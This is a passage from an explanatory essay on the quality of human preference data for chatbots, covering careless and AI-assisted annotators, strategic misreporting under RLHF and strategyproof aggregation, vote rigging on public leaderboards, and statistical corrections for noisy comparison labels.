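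Their survey also included a multiple-choice question to check that people had understood a paragraph. Commercial chatbots answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, but only 67% of the suspected chatbot users did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think some people used a chatbot for the written answers and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly themselves.

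*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, in which 44% of the annotations come with an explanation of the choice. If Xu and Malkin are right, a well-written explanation can accompany a careless choice, so asking for explanations may not ensure that annotators answer carefully.

Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants on Mechanical Turk may have used a language model even though copy and paste was blocked, while 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, no AI use was detected among participants who were asked not to use it, but only 8% were suspected of using it without that request, so the difference amounts to four people.

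*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a higher estimate of this kind of help, from a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models for open-ended questions. That is a much looser criterion than being caught using one in a particular five-minute survey. In Mercer's poll, only about 1% of written answers looked AI-generated, but the poll was in 2024, and subtler AI answers would have escaped notice.

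*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* separates this kind of help from full delegation, where an AI agent takes the entire survey. Two studies that tried to measure full delegation got very different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11% to 16% of the Mechanical Turk responses and in 1% or fewer on the other platforms, and even the detected responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of AI agents. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests across seven platforms, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

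There are reasons to doubt both studies. Prolific funded the first one and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had earlier shown that AI agents could get past survey checks, objected that outside researchers can't test Prolific's detection tool. A study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), gives some support for a low rate on Prolific, since 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents could pass. The second study is weak in its comparison group, because people who take a test in person are probably more attentive than people at home. Some of the online failures may therefore have come from careless humans.

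Gordon's team concluded that differences between human respondents were a much bigger problem than AI. Panels that recruit their own members gave better data than marketplaces that resell access to other panels. Those panels cost more per person but less per good response.

All these studies looked at surveys, so the rates could differ for comparisons. Choosing between two answers requires no writing, so annotators have less reason to open a chatbot, though an AI agent that controls the browser could do the clicking. If annotators let a language model choose, its choices won't resemble random clicks. It may pass the attention checks, and if many annotators use the same model, their answers will all reflect its preferences, which shuffling the sides won't cancel out.

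### The answers people didn't choose

Even people who make their own choices may not be firmly committed to them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people on Prolific to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers each. For half of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had selected on a second page and asked them to explain their choice. Four times per person, this page instead showed the answer they had rejected, presented as the one they had picked. Participants failed to detect 91% of these 200 swaps.

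The software made each swap, which doesn't happen in ordinary annotation, after recording the choice, so the 91% figure doesn't show that any recorded choice was wrong. A participant could have read both answers, chosen the better one for a good reason and then trusted the page to keep showing that choice. Wu's paper also reports a separate experiment on training with corrupted labels, but the swaps corrupted no labels.

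The 91% also includes people who may have noticed something. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not the answer they had selected. In 34.5% of the swaps, participants raised no objection but wrote an explanation that fitted their original choice, so they evidently remembered some of what they had read. In 21%, the explanation fitted the swapped answer, which is the clearest evidence that people will defend a choice they didn't make. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". A careless annotator might well write that, but so might a careful one who dislikes writing explanations. (Language models did most of this sorting, with a manual check.)

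People other than bored online workers also miss swaps. In an earlier experiment that Wu cites, people chose between photographs of faces and failed to notice 87% of the swaps. The new result therefore shows that annotators are often not committed enough to their choices to object when someone misreports them, which is a different problem from not reading the answers.

Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on their pairs only 56% of the time, a figure that is more relevant to label quality. The pairs came from a public dataset made by the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers agreed with their own annotators about 63% of the time. If Wu's participants would also have reached 63% by reading carefully, about half of their answers would have to be random to produce 56%. But Wu used only a small selection of pairs with short responses, and careful readers might agree with the labels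 less often on those.

### Inconsistent answers from attentive people

Asking people to repeat comparisons is a direct way to find out how stable their choices are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a gap in this direction, but the sample is so small that chance could explain it.

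These figures, like the agreement rate among the InstructGPT contractors, don't show how many people were paying attention. Attentive participants with stable preferences would produce the same figures if the utility difference were about 1.7 for the clear pairs and 0.9 for the close ones. Participants would also reach 68% overall if they answered 36% of the pairs with perfect consistency and guessed on the rest.

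Disagreement between annotators is just as ambiguous a sign of carelessness. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found more disagreement among people who had gone back and forth between the two answers at least twice, and who were presumably trying to decide rather than rushing. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers disagreed more about texts that other annotators, human or AI, also found ambiguous. Because a single apathetic vote is hard to spot, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) suggests checking whether the ranking of chatbots implied by all of one person's votes resembles other people's.

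High consistency doesn't prove that an annotator is careful, either. Someone who always picks the longer answer would repeat every choice three days later, so she would look more consistent than a careful reader, who would reverse some choices on close pairs.

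## When does it pay to answer untruthfully, and how far can one person move the result?

A false answer benefits a person only if they care about the result, have some influence over it, and get closer to what they want by lying than by telling the truth. How far one person can move the result depends mostly on how the developer combines the answers. Under some methods, one annotator can outweigh ten honest ones, while under others, annotators gain nothing by answering falsely.

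### Who has a stake in the answers?

A contractor paid to compare chatbot answers may never use the chatbot, and probably gains more by working fast than by changing how it behaves. Annotators have a stake in the result if they will use the finished model themselves, or if they want it to spread their views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of annotators who misreport their preferences so that a language model will favour their own narratives.

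In a public ranking, the companies whose models are ranked have the most to gain from untruthful answers. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, point out that rankings affect which models people use and companies' publicity, funding and revenue. In a survey, the incentive to answer untruthfully depends on what respondents expect to follow from their answers. People who think a company will use their answers to set its price have a reason to understate what they would pay, while people who want a new park and don't expect to be charged for it have a reason to overstate it.

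In a forced-choice personality test, people pick the statement that describes them best. Job applicants who take one have the most direct stake in the result, because their answers determine their own score. Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, describes faking as motivated behaviour that depends on both the person and the situation. Patients may also fake answers to get a diagnosis or compensation.

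Some people answer untruthfully to gain influence or money rather than a particular result. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) mentions weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to give their forecast more weight in a combined one, and Mechanical Turk workers who falsely claim to own a device to get better-paid tasks.

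### Averaging rewards exaggeration

Suppose five annotators will share a chatbot, and each has an ideal for how much weight it should give to brevity. Their ideals are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and each of them wants the final weight to be as close as possible to their own. If the developer averages five honest answers, the result is 5. If the last annotator answers as if she wanted 18, the average becomes

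(2 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 18) / 5 = 7

The result is now 1 away from her ideal instead of 3. Answering 23 would have moved it to exactly 8, her ideal. The group does worse, since the distances from the result to the five people's ideals add up to 12 instead of 8.

If the developer takes the median (the middle answer), the result stays at 5 whether she says 8, 18 or 1,000. She can change it only by answering below 5, which moves it away from what she wants. An answer of 3, for example, would lower the median to 4. Similarly, people who want less than 5 can only raise the result by misreporting, and the person who wants 5 already has it. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting.

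*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) cites Hervé Moulin's 1980 proof that, on a line, all strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and never choose a result everyone would want to change are variants of the median. The proof assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that a person likes the result less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction. Someone who would accept a very terse chatbot or a very thorough one, but hates anything in between, doesn't have single-peaked preferences and might gain by lying even under the median.

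The median also ignores honest extremes. If the last annotator really wanted 18, it would still be 5.

### Exaggerating with two buttons

An annotator who can only choose A or B can still exaggerate her weight to 18 by choosing as someone with that weight would. Suppose that in every pair one answer is a paragraph shorter and the two are otherwise equally good, and that a brevity weight of 10 corresponds to a utility difference of 1. With her real weight of 8, the utility difference is 0.8, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she picks the shorter answer 69% of the time. With a weight of 18, she would pick it 86% of the time. In 100 pairs, she has to switch about 17 choices from the longer answer to the shorter one. A developer who estimates each annotator's weight separately will put hers at about 18, and the average of the five weights will be about 7.

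An analyst can't tell from the 100 answers that she is exaggerating, because an honest annotator with an ideal of 18 would produce the same pattern. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting in the same way, with a strategic annotator drawing her answers from the Bradley–Terry model using false weights instead of her own. Exaggerating would even make her look more reliable in a consistency check. If she saw the same pair twice, she would give the same answer 76% of the time when exaggerating and 57% of the time when honest, so a developer who gives reliable annotators more weight could end up rewarding exaggeration. To tell strategy from honest disagreement, an analyst needs evidence from outside the comparisons, such as how the same person answers when nothing depends on the result.

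Most developers pool all the clicks and train one reward model rather than estimating a weight for each annotator, which limits how far one person can move the result. If the five annotators answer honestly and equally often, together they pick the shorter answer 62% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 5. If the last one always picks the shorter answer, the pooled share rises to 68% and the weight to 7.7, and she can't raise either further. Among 1,000 annotators, the same behaviour would raise the share by only 0.03 percentage points.

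### What one strategic annotator can do to RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that keep each annotator's answers separate and try to serve everyone. In their model, each annotator gives every feature of an answer a weight, and utility is the weighted sum of the features. They call a training method strategyproof if, for every annotator and whatever the others report,

expected utility after honest answers ≥ expected utility after false answers

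Utility here means how much the annotator likes the trained model according to her real weights. The definition uses expected values because even an honest annotator's choices are partly random.

The paper gives a small example in which a method that maximises total utility fails this test. The features are abstract in the paper, but they could be brevity and warmth. Reply A is fairly brief and fairly warm, and reply B is very brief but not warm at all. Annotator 1 cares only about brevity and annotator 2 only about warmth.

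| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 1, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if annotator 1 pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both annotators are honest, the model learns to give reply A. Annotator 1 doesn't care about warmth, but if she pretends to dislike it, the model learns to give reply B and her utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar trick works on MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator.

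A single strategic annotator can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with an example like the following. Suppose ten annotators each get a utility of 1 from reply A and nothing from reply B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. B also contains emoji, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims to love emoji so much that B is worth 11 to her, B wins by 11 to 10 in reported utility. The real total utility falls from 10 to 0.01, and she gains only 0.01.

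The proof generously assumes that every annotator supplies unlimited data and that the strategic one can claim a preference as strong as all the others' combined. If the developer capped everyone's utility at 1, the strategic annotator couldn't outweigh the other ten. Pooling everyone's clicks would also stop her. If the ten honest annotators choose A 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a utility difference of 1, and the eleventh always chooses B, A still gets 66% of the clicks.

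### The price of a strategyproof method

A developer could make lying pointless by following one annotator's preferences alone. She would have no reason to lie, and nobody else's answers would matter, but the model may suit only her. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof method has a similar worst case, in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total utility, where k is the number of annotators.

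An example with five annotators shows where 1/k comes from. Each has a different favourite model, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. All five have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total of 4.95, while choosing anyone's favourite gives 1, about a fifth as much. With 100 annotators, a favourite would give about a hundredth as much as the shared second choice.

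The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. The theorem implies that if there are at least three possible results and voters may have any preferences, a strategyproof rule without randomness must always follow the same voter. Adding randomness helps little, because a random strategyproof rule can only mix rules that follow one voter with rules that choose between two fixed options. When there are many possible results, such a mixture will rarely choose the shared second choice.

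The 1/k figure is a worst case, and more data can't improve it. But a strategyproof method doesn't always perform k times worse, because a group of like-minded people would lose nothing by following one of its members.

### A median for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by restricting the problem and using the median. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each annotator's weights separately, with a margin of error around each estimate, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable set of medians that the margins of error allow.

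The algorithm assumes that the developer can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently. The best model then maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. Only the signs of the medians matter, so a person can't change the result by exaggerating a preference.

Real features often conflict. A very short answer, for example, can't also be thorough. The median can then fail. In the following example, the developer has to choose between two replies. Reply A scores 0.5 on both brevity and warmth, and reply B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

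| | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With the median weights, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.375, so A wins. But annotator 1 values B at 0.75 and A at 0.7. If she claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth drops to 0, A's score falls to 0.25, and B wins.

Even when the assumption holds, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can let an annotator gain by answering untruthfully. If the comparisons cover all the features well, the limit on her gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she answers, so answering four times as many halves it.

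Kleine Buening and colleagues calculate how far the resulting model can fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming good coverage, the limit is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. Adding annotators shrinks the first term but increases the second. If a developer doubles the number of annotators, each of them has to answer four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, which makes eight times as many comparisons in total.

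The first term relies on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows, which happens if preferences are spread symmetrically but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly dislike jokes, with a weight of −1, and 40% love them, with a weight of 3. The average weight is 0.6, so more jokes would raise total utility. But the median is −1, so the algorithm removes as many jokes as it can, however many annotators take part.

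### Later work on the trade-off

Another way to remove the incentive to lie is to pick one annotator at random and follow her preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies this rule, called random dictatorship. An annotator's answers matter only if she is picked, and in that case truthful answers serve her best. The developer doesn't have to hold a lottery for every question, because a single model that gives different answers with the right probabilities can match the lottery's expected effect on everyone, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

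Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can also lose almost all of the achievable utility, typically when a small group cares a great deal about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They then estimated people's preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. In all four cases, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total utility, partly because people in the kidney and food data disagreed more about how much things mattered than about which direction was better. But the calculation treats the recorded choices as honest. Some annotators in the chatbot data would also have been worse off than with a model that chose at random.

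The same paper finds that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof if annotators always choose the option they prefer, however small the difference. Nobody can then exaggerate, because an annotator who slightly prefers shorter answers already picks the shorter one every time. When answers are noisier, annotators can still exaggerate, as in the example of the annotator who switched 17 clicks.

This seems to contradict *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which says that the way RLHF pools preferences can give annotators a reason to misreport. It cites a result that RLHF implicitly ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. The Borda count is known to reward insincere votes. The two claims are compatible if they are about different uses of the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the finished model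 chooses between pairs of answers with the probabilities it learned, on the same mix of questions as in training. If a developer instead uses the scores to pick a single winner, as a public ranking does, the Borda count's weakness to insincere votes matters again.

Hao and Duan also object to the median, but because it never gives full weight to the best-informed person. If four drivers guess that a road is clear and a fifth can see a traffic jam, the median follows the guesses. They prove that the resulting loss doesn't shrink with experience. Their alternative gives more weight to people whose past answers proved accurate, which keeps people truthful and makes the average loss per round fall towards zero. It works for traffic reports because road sensors later show who was right, but there is no comparable check for a question such as whether a reply is too blunt.

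### Strategic answers in surveys and job tests

These proofs show when people could gain by lying, but people may not notice the opportunity or may not take it. In surveys, a stake in the result can even encourage honesty. *Truth in Consequentiality* combines a model of how people answer a series of yes/no questions about public projects with a field experiment in which some decisions were financially binding and others had no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully in such surveys, as long as they see more than a weak chance of influencing policy.

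Answering truthfully makes sense for a single choice between two options. If each vote for an option makes it more likely to win, voting for the worse one can only help the worse one, and someone whose answer has no effect has no particular reason to think about it. The argument weakens when one choice can affect another. Someone may reject a decent project in the first question because they hope a later question will offer a better one. With three options, someone may choose their second favourite because they fear that their least favourite will win.

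Many choice experiments include the status quo as an option. A respondent who likes one new project and dreads another might choose the status quo as a safe compromise, which would be a strategic answer of the latter kind. Analysts could easily mistake that answer for a bias against change. *Public Resource Allocation, Strategic Behavior, and Status Quo Bias in Choice Experiments* describes how they usually interpret a choice of the status quo that way, while taking a choice of a new project as a sign of what people want.

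The evidence of deliberate misreporting is much stronger in job tests. Designers of forced-choice tests put equally flattering statements together, so that an applicant can't simply pick the one that sounds best. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, combined studies of how well this works. It reduces faking but doesn't prevent it. How much remains depends on the scoring:

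- In ipsative tests, where an applicant's scores for different traits depend on one another and show only which traits are strongest in that person, faking raised scores for conscientiousness by 1.27 standard deviations. That would lift an average person above about 90% of honest test-takers.
- In quasi-ipsative tests, where a higher score on one trait doesn't necessarily lower the others, faking raised them by 0.49 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 69%.

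Martínez and Salgado found less faking among real job applicants than in experiments. Experiments often tell people to fake, so they show how far people can distort their answers, while studies of applicants better show how far people actually do. Comparing applicants with non-applicants is still imperfect, because the two groups may really differ.

In three earlier meta-analyses of ordinary tests, where people rate one statement at a time, job applicants scored on average 0.30, 0.53 and 0.70 standard deviations higher than people with no job at stake. Individual studies that compared such ratings with forced choice had mixed results. One found an effect of 0.26 for forced choice and 0.96 for ratings, while another found that faking affected both formats to a similar degree.

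An applicant has far more to gain from answering untruthfully than most annotators do, because the applicant's score depends entirely on their own answers, while an annotator's answers are combined with thousands of others. Still, the results show that making people choose between two options doesn't make them honest, particularly when they can guess which one an employer would prefer.

### How easily can votes move a public ranking?

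When the leading models are close, very few votes can decide which one comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner. In a dataset of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, removing two was enough. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have an outsized effect in the Bradley–Terry model, for the same reason that a mistaken click on an obvious pair does.

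Nobody knows whether those two votes were strategic, careless or sincere. The search also looked for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never have this effect. Basketball rankings were fragile too, and removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes to change the top model.

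Deliberately adding votes can move a model much further. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank, even with about 1.7 million existing votes. In a smaller dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, Fleisig and colleagues found that many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes, and some gained 15 to 20 places with up to 10,000.

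Both teams worked with stored votes rather than the live ranking, so their results show how vulnerable rankings are, but not how often anyone manipulates them. The main results of Fleisig and colleagues also assume that the manipulator knows which models wrote the anonymous replies. They found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. But its rankings for more specialised tasks, such as coding, are closer in size to the dataset they tested.

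The simplest defences limit how many votes each person can cast. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) evaluates defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack. If a website requires verified accounts and allows 20 votes on each, someone who wants to cast 2,000 votes needs 100 accounts. The paper also recommends better detection of malicious votes, and its researchers have worked with the Chatbot Arena team to make the ranking more robust.

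Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, since honest votes should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. They would also stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting, and give different kinds of question equal weight so that a large number of one kind can't dominate the result. They admit that manipulation would still be hard to detect if a group shared the work or if a voter answered honestly most of the time.

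Another defence is to change how the ranking counts votes. Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the Bradley–Terry model that gives more weight to wins by strong models. When a company submits extra models to manipulate the ranking, this version cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but slightly raised the average possible gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The idea comes from a variant of the Borda count that gives a voter's first choice one point, the second half a point and the third a third of a point. In the Pacific, Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and researchers have documented successful strategic voting there. Nauru uses the variant, and people try the same tactics there, but the tactics seem to work far less well.

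## What does a model lose if it ignores these effects?

Random errors mostly increase the number of comparisons a developer needs. A model trained on them usually still learns which of two options people prefer, but it underestimates how strongly they prefer it. This matters when the model has to weigh serious faults against small ones. Strategic answers, and any other errors that consistently favor one side, can make the model rank the wrong option higher, and collecting more comparisons doesn't correct them.

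### Fatigue, coin flips and strategic votes in one calculation

Suppose many annotators compare a better chatbot answer with a worse one. An analyst assumes they were all attentive and honest, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the share of clicks into a utility difference. The table shows the estimate if fatigue has lowered everyone's scale to 0.78, if 20% of the clicks are coin flips, or if 20% of annotators always vote for one of the two answers for strategic reasons.

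| True difference | Fatigue | Coin flips | Strategic votes for the worse answer | Strategic votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 1.83 | 1.16 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 3.90 | 2.14 | 1.35 | 5.22 |

Fatigue shrinks every estimated difference by the same proportion, so the estimates still have the right order and relative sizes. The shrinkage may not affect training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that developers commonly normalise reward scores to remove differences in scale, which would undo it.

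Real fatigue shrinks some estimated differences more than others. If half the answers come from fresh annotators with a scale of 1 and half from tired ones with a scale of 0.5, a model that ignores fatigue estimates a true difference of 1 as 0.74 and a true difference of 3 as 2.04, so the larger difference shrinks slightly more. If a project always puts its medical questions last, fatigue shrinks the estimated preferences about medical answers relative to all the others.

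Coin flips shrink large differences more than small ones. At a true difference of 1, attentive annotators choose the better answer 73.1% of the time, so its overall share is

0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 50% = 68.5%

which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a difference of 0.78. However bad the worse answer is, it gets half of the coin flips, or 10% of all clicks. The estimate therefore can't exceed ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Rescaling doesn't solve this, because the factor that turns 0.78 back into 1 turns 1.83 into only 2.36 instead of 3.

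This compression can lead a developer to choose the wrong chatbot. Suppose version A gives a slightly flawed answer to every question, with a penalty of 1 each time, while version B answers 60% of questions perfectly and makes a serious mistake, with a penalty of 3, on the other 40%. Version A is better, with an average penalty of 1 against 1.2 for version B. Under the coin-flip estimates, the average penalty is 0.78 for A and 0.4 × 1.83 = 0.73 for B, so the developer picks B. Under the fatigue estimates, the averages are 0.78 and 0.94, so the developer picks A.

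Coin-flip choices also make the estimated gaps between answers inconsistent. If answer A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and C beats D by 1, then A should beat D by 3. If 20% of choices are coin flips, the three estimated gaps add up to about 2.3, but a direct comparison of A and D gives 1.83. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its scores can't match all of these estimates, and how far they are from each one depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

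An analyst who knows the error rate can reverse the compression. A coin flip contradicts the annotator's own choice half the time, so 20% coin flips have the same effect as flipping 10% of the labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the formula. If m is the measured difference, η the share of flipped labels, and a = η/(1 − η), then

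true difference = ln[(e^m − a) / (1 − a × e^m)]

With η = 0.1, this turns 0.78 back into 1 and 1.83 back into 3. But when the differences are large, the result is sensitive to the assumed error rate. An analyst who assumed that 12% of labels were flipped would get 1.06 and 3.7. Wang and colleagues point out that the rate can't be observed in practice, so they treat a as a tunable setting.

Strategic votes can put the worse answer ahead, which neither fatigue nor coin flips can do. This would happen at any true difference below about 0.51. In the table, it happens at 0.4, where the better answer gets 47.9% of the clicks. With 100 clicks, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the analyst can't tell which answer is ahead. With 10,000 clicks, it is half a point, and the analyst will be confident that the worse answer is better. Errors that many annotators share can have the same effect.

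More data does help with random errors, though the price is higher than one might expect. If 20% of answers are coin flips, the analyst needs 25% more answers to replace the wasted ones. But the coin flips stay in the dataset and dilute the rest. To detect a small difference as reliably as before, the analyst needs 1/0.8², or about 1.56 times as many answers. (An analyst who keeps only the clicks also loses whatever the response times could have added about the strength of each preference.)

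### What happens when people answer the same question twice

Analysts need an error rate to find out how much their own estimates have shrunk, and they can get one by repeating a question. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, using 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents. The main part replicated eight published choice experiments in political science, on subjects such as immigrants, climate agreements, housing developments and political candidates. Each of 3,289 people took two of the eight, picked at random. Each experiment had five choices between two options, then a sixth that repeated the first with the left and right sides switched.

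When people answered the same question twice, moments apart, only 73.0% to 80.7% made the same choice both times, depending on the experiment, with an average of 77%. Choosing at random would give 50%. None of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing a repeat.

The new results closely matched the published ones, with a median correlation of 0.9. So a choice experiment can replicate well even when people often contradict themselves, because the same errors shrink the results each time.

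Clayton and colleagues call a recorded choice that is the opposite of the person's preference a swapping error, and write τ for its probability. Someone gives the same answer twice if both answers match their preference or both are swapped:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Solving for τ gives

τ = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

At 77% agreement, τ is about 0.13, so roughly 13% of the recorded choices are the opposite of what people prefer.

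To see what this does to the results, suppose that a share p of people prefer a candidate. The share who choose the candidate in the survey is

p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ = τ + (1 − 2τ)p

The effect of a feature, such as the candidate's experience, is the difference between two such shares, one with the feature and one without. The τ at the front cancels out, so the measured effect is (1 − 2τ) times the real one. At 77% agreement, 1 − 2τ is 0.735, so a measured effect of 0.10 becomes 0.10/0.735 = 0.136 after correction, which means the feature changes the preferences of about 14 people in 100 instead of 10.

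The correction increases the margin of error by at least the same factor, so it doesn't make a doubtful effect certain. In simulations by Clayton and colleagues, corrected estimates were still closer to the truth than uncorrected ones in almost all cases. The exceptions were effects close to zero in data with unusually many errors.

Their method can also estimate the error rate in old surveys that never repeated a question. In an experiment with seven features, two questions can differ in up to seven of them. The more alike two questions are, the more often people answer them the same way. The researchers draw a line through these agreement rates and extend it to the point where the questions would be identical. In all eight experiments, the resulting estimate came close to the agreement rate they measured directly. Chatbot answers don't come with a list of features to count, so a developer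 would probably have to repeat some comparisons.

### How two groups can trade places

Within one group, the correction always makes an effect larger. How it changes comparisons between groups is harder to predict, because some groups answer more consistently than others. Clayton and colleagues often found lower agreement among younger, non-white and male respondents.

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two groups of annotators cares more about brevity. Making an answer shorter raises its chance of being chosen by 0.10 in the first group and 0.09 in the second. When annotators repeat a comparison, those in the first group make the same choice 85% of the time and those in the second 70%.

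| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Repeat agreement | 85% | 70% |
| 1 − 2τ | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Corrected effect | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The second group seemed to care slightly less about brevity, but it actually cares more. Its answers were just less consistent.

This also happens with real data. Clayton and colleagues made 4,422 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women, in their eight experiments. The correction increased the estimated difference between the groups in about 82% of cases, reduced it in about 12% and reversed it in about 5%. They warn that these percentages don't predict what will happen in any new study.

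In one of the reversed cases, a published study found Republicans more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners. After the correction, Democrats were more opposed. In another study, men and women differed by 4 percentage points in their views on immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorisation. The correction reduced this gap to half a point, small enough to be due to chance. A third study found little difference between the parties in preferences about neighbourhoods, but after the correction Democrats were about 4 points more opposed than Republicans to living in the richest ones.

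### What repeat agreement can and can't measure

Clayton and colleagues found little evidence that inattention explains these contradictions. They had already excluded people who failed an attention check, and agreement was still only 77%. In a separate survey, people answered a choice experiment and some ordinary political questions, then repeated both about a week later. Their answers matched 79.5% of the time in the choice experiment and between 86.7% and 97.4% of the time on the ordinary questions. The researchers suspect the gap arises because weighing several features against one another is harder.

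Swapping error also includes the ordinary hesitation of attentive people, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. Applying this correction to Bradley–Terry utilities would therefore count that hesitation twice.

The correction assumes that people's preferences don't change between the two questions, that an error on the first doesn't make an error on the second more or less likely, and that errors are unrelated to which option people prefer. It also uses one error rate for everybody in a group, which can make the correction too small.

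Suppose that 46% of people click at random and the rest never make a mistake. Repeat agreement is then 77%, as in the real surveys, but the measured effect is only 54% of the true effect. An effect measured as 0.10 should be corrected to 0.185, but the formula gives only 0.136. The attention checks make such an extreme split unlikely, but the differences in consistency between groups suggest that error rates vary from person to person.

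The evidence that errors don't depend on the options is better. Clayton and colleagues tested 48 pairs of news articles on two separate samples of people. If some pairs were more confusing than others, the confusing ones should have produced low agreement in both samples, but the correlation in agreement between the samples was only 0.23, which chance could explain. The same correlation was 0.85 for types of respondent. Agreement also didn't depend systematically on how different the two options were.

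That result is strange under the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts more agreement the further apart two options are in utility. Two candidates who differ in every feature may still be equally appealing, which could explain part of it. But it would be risky to assume that errors are equally common on all pairs of chatbot answers, because one answer is sometimes plainly wrong.

The correction also does not remove a consistent bias. An annotator who always picks the longer answer never contradicts herself, so her estimated swapping error is zero and her influence on the result does not change.

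### Training reward models on flipped labels

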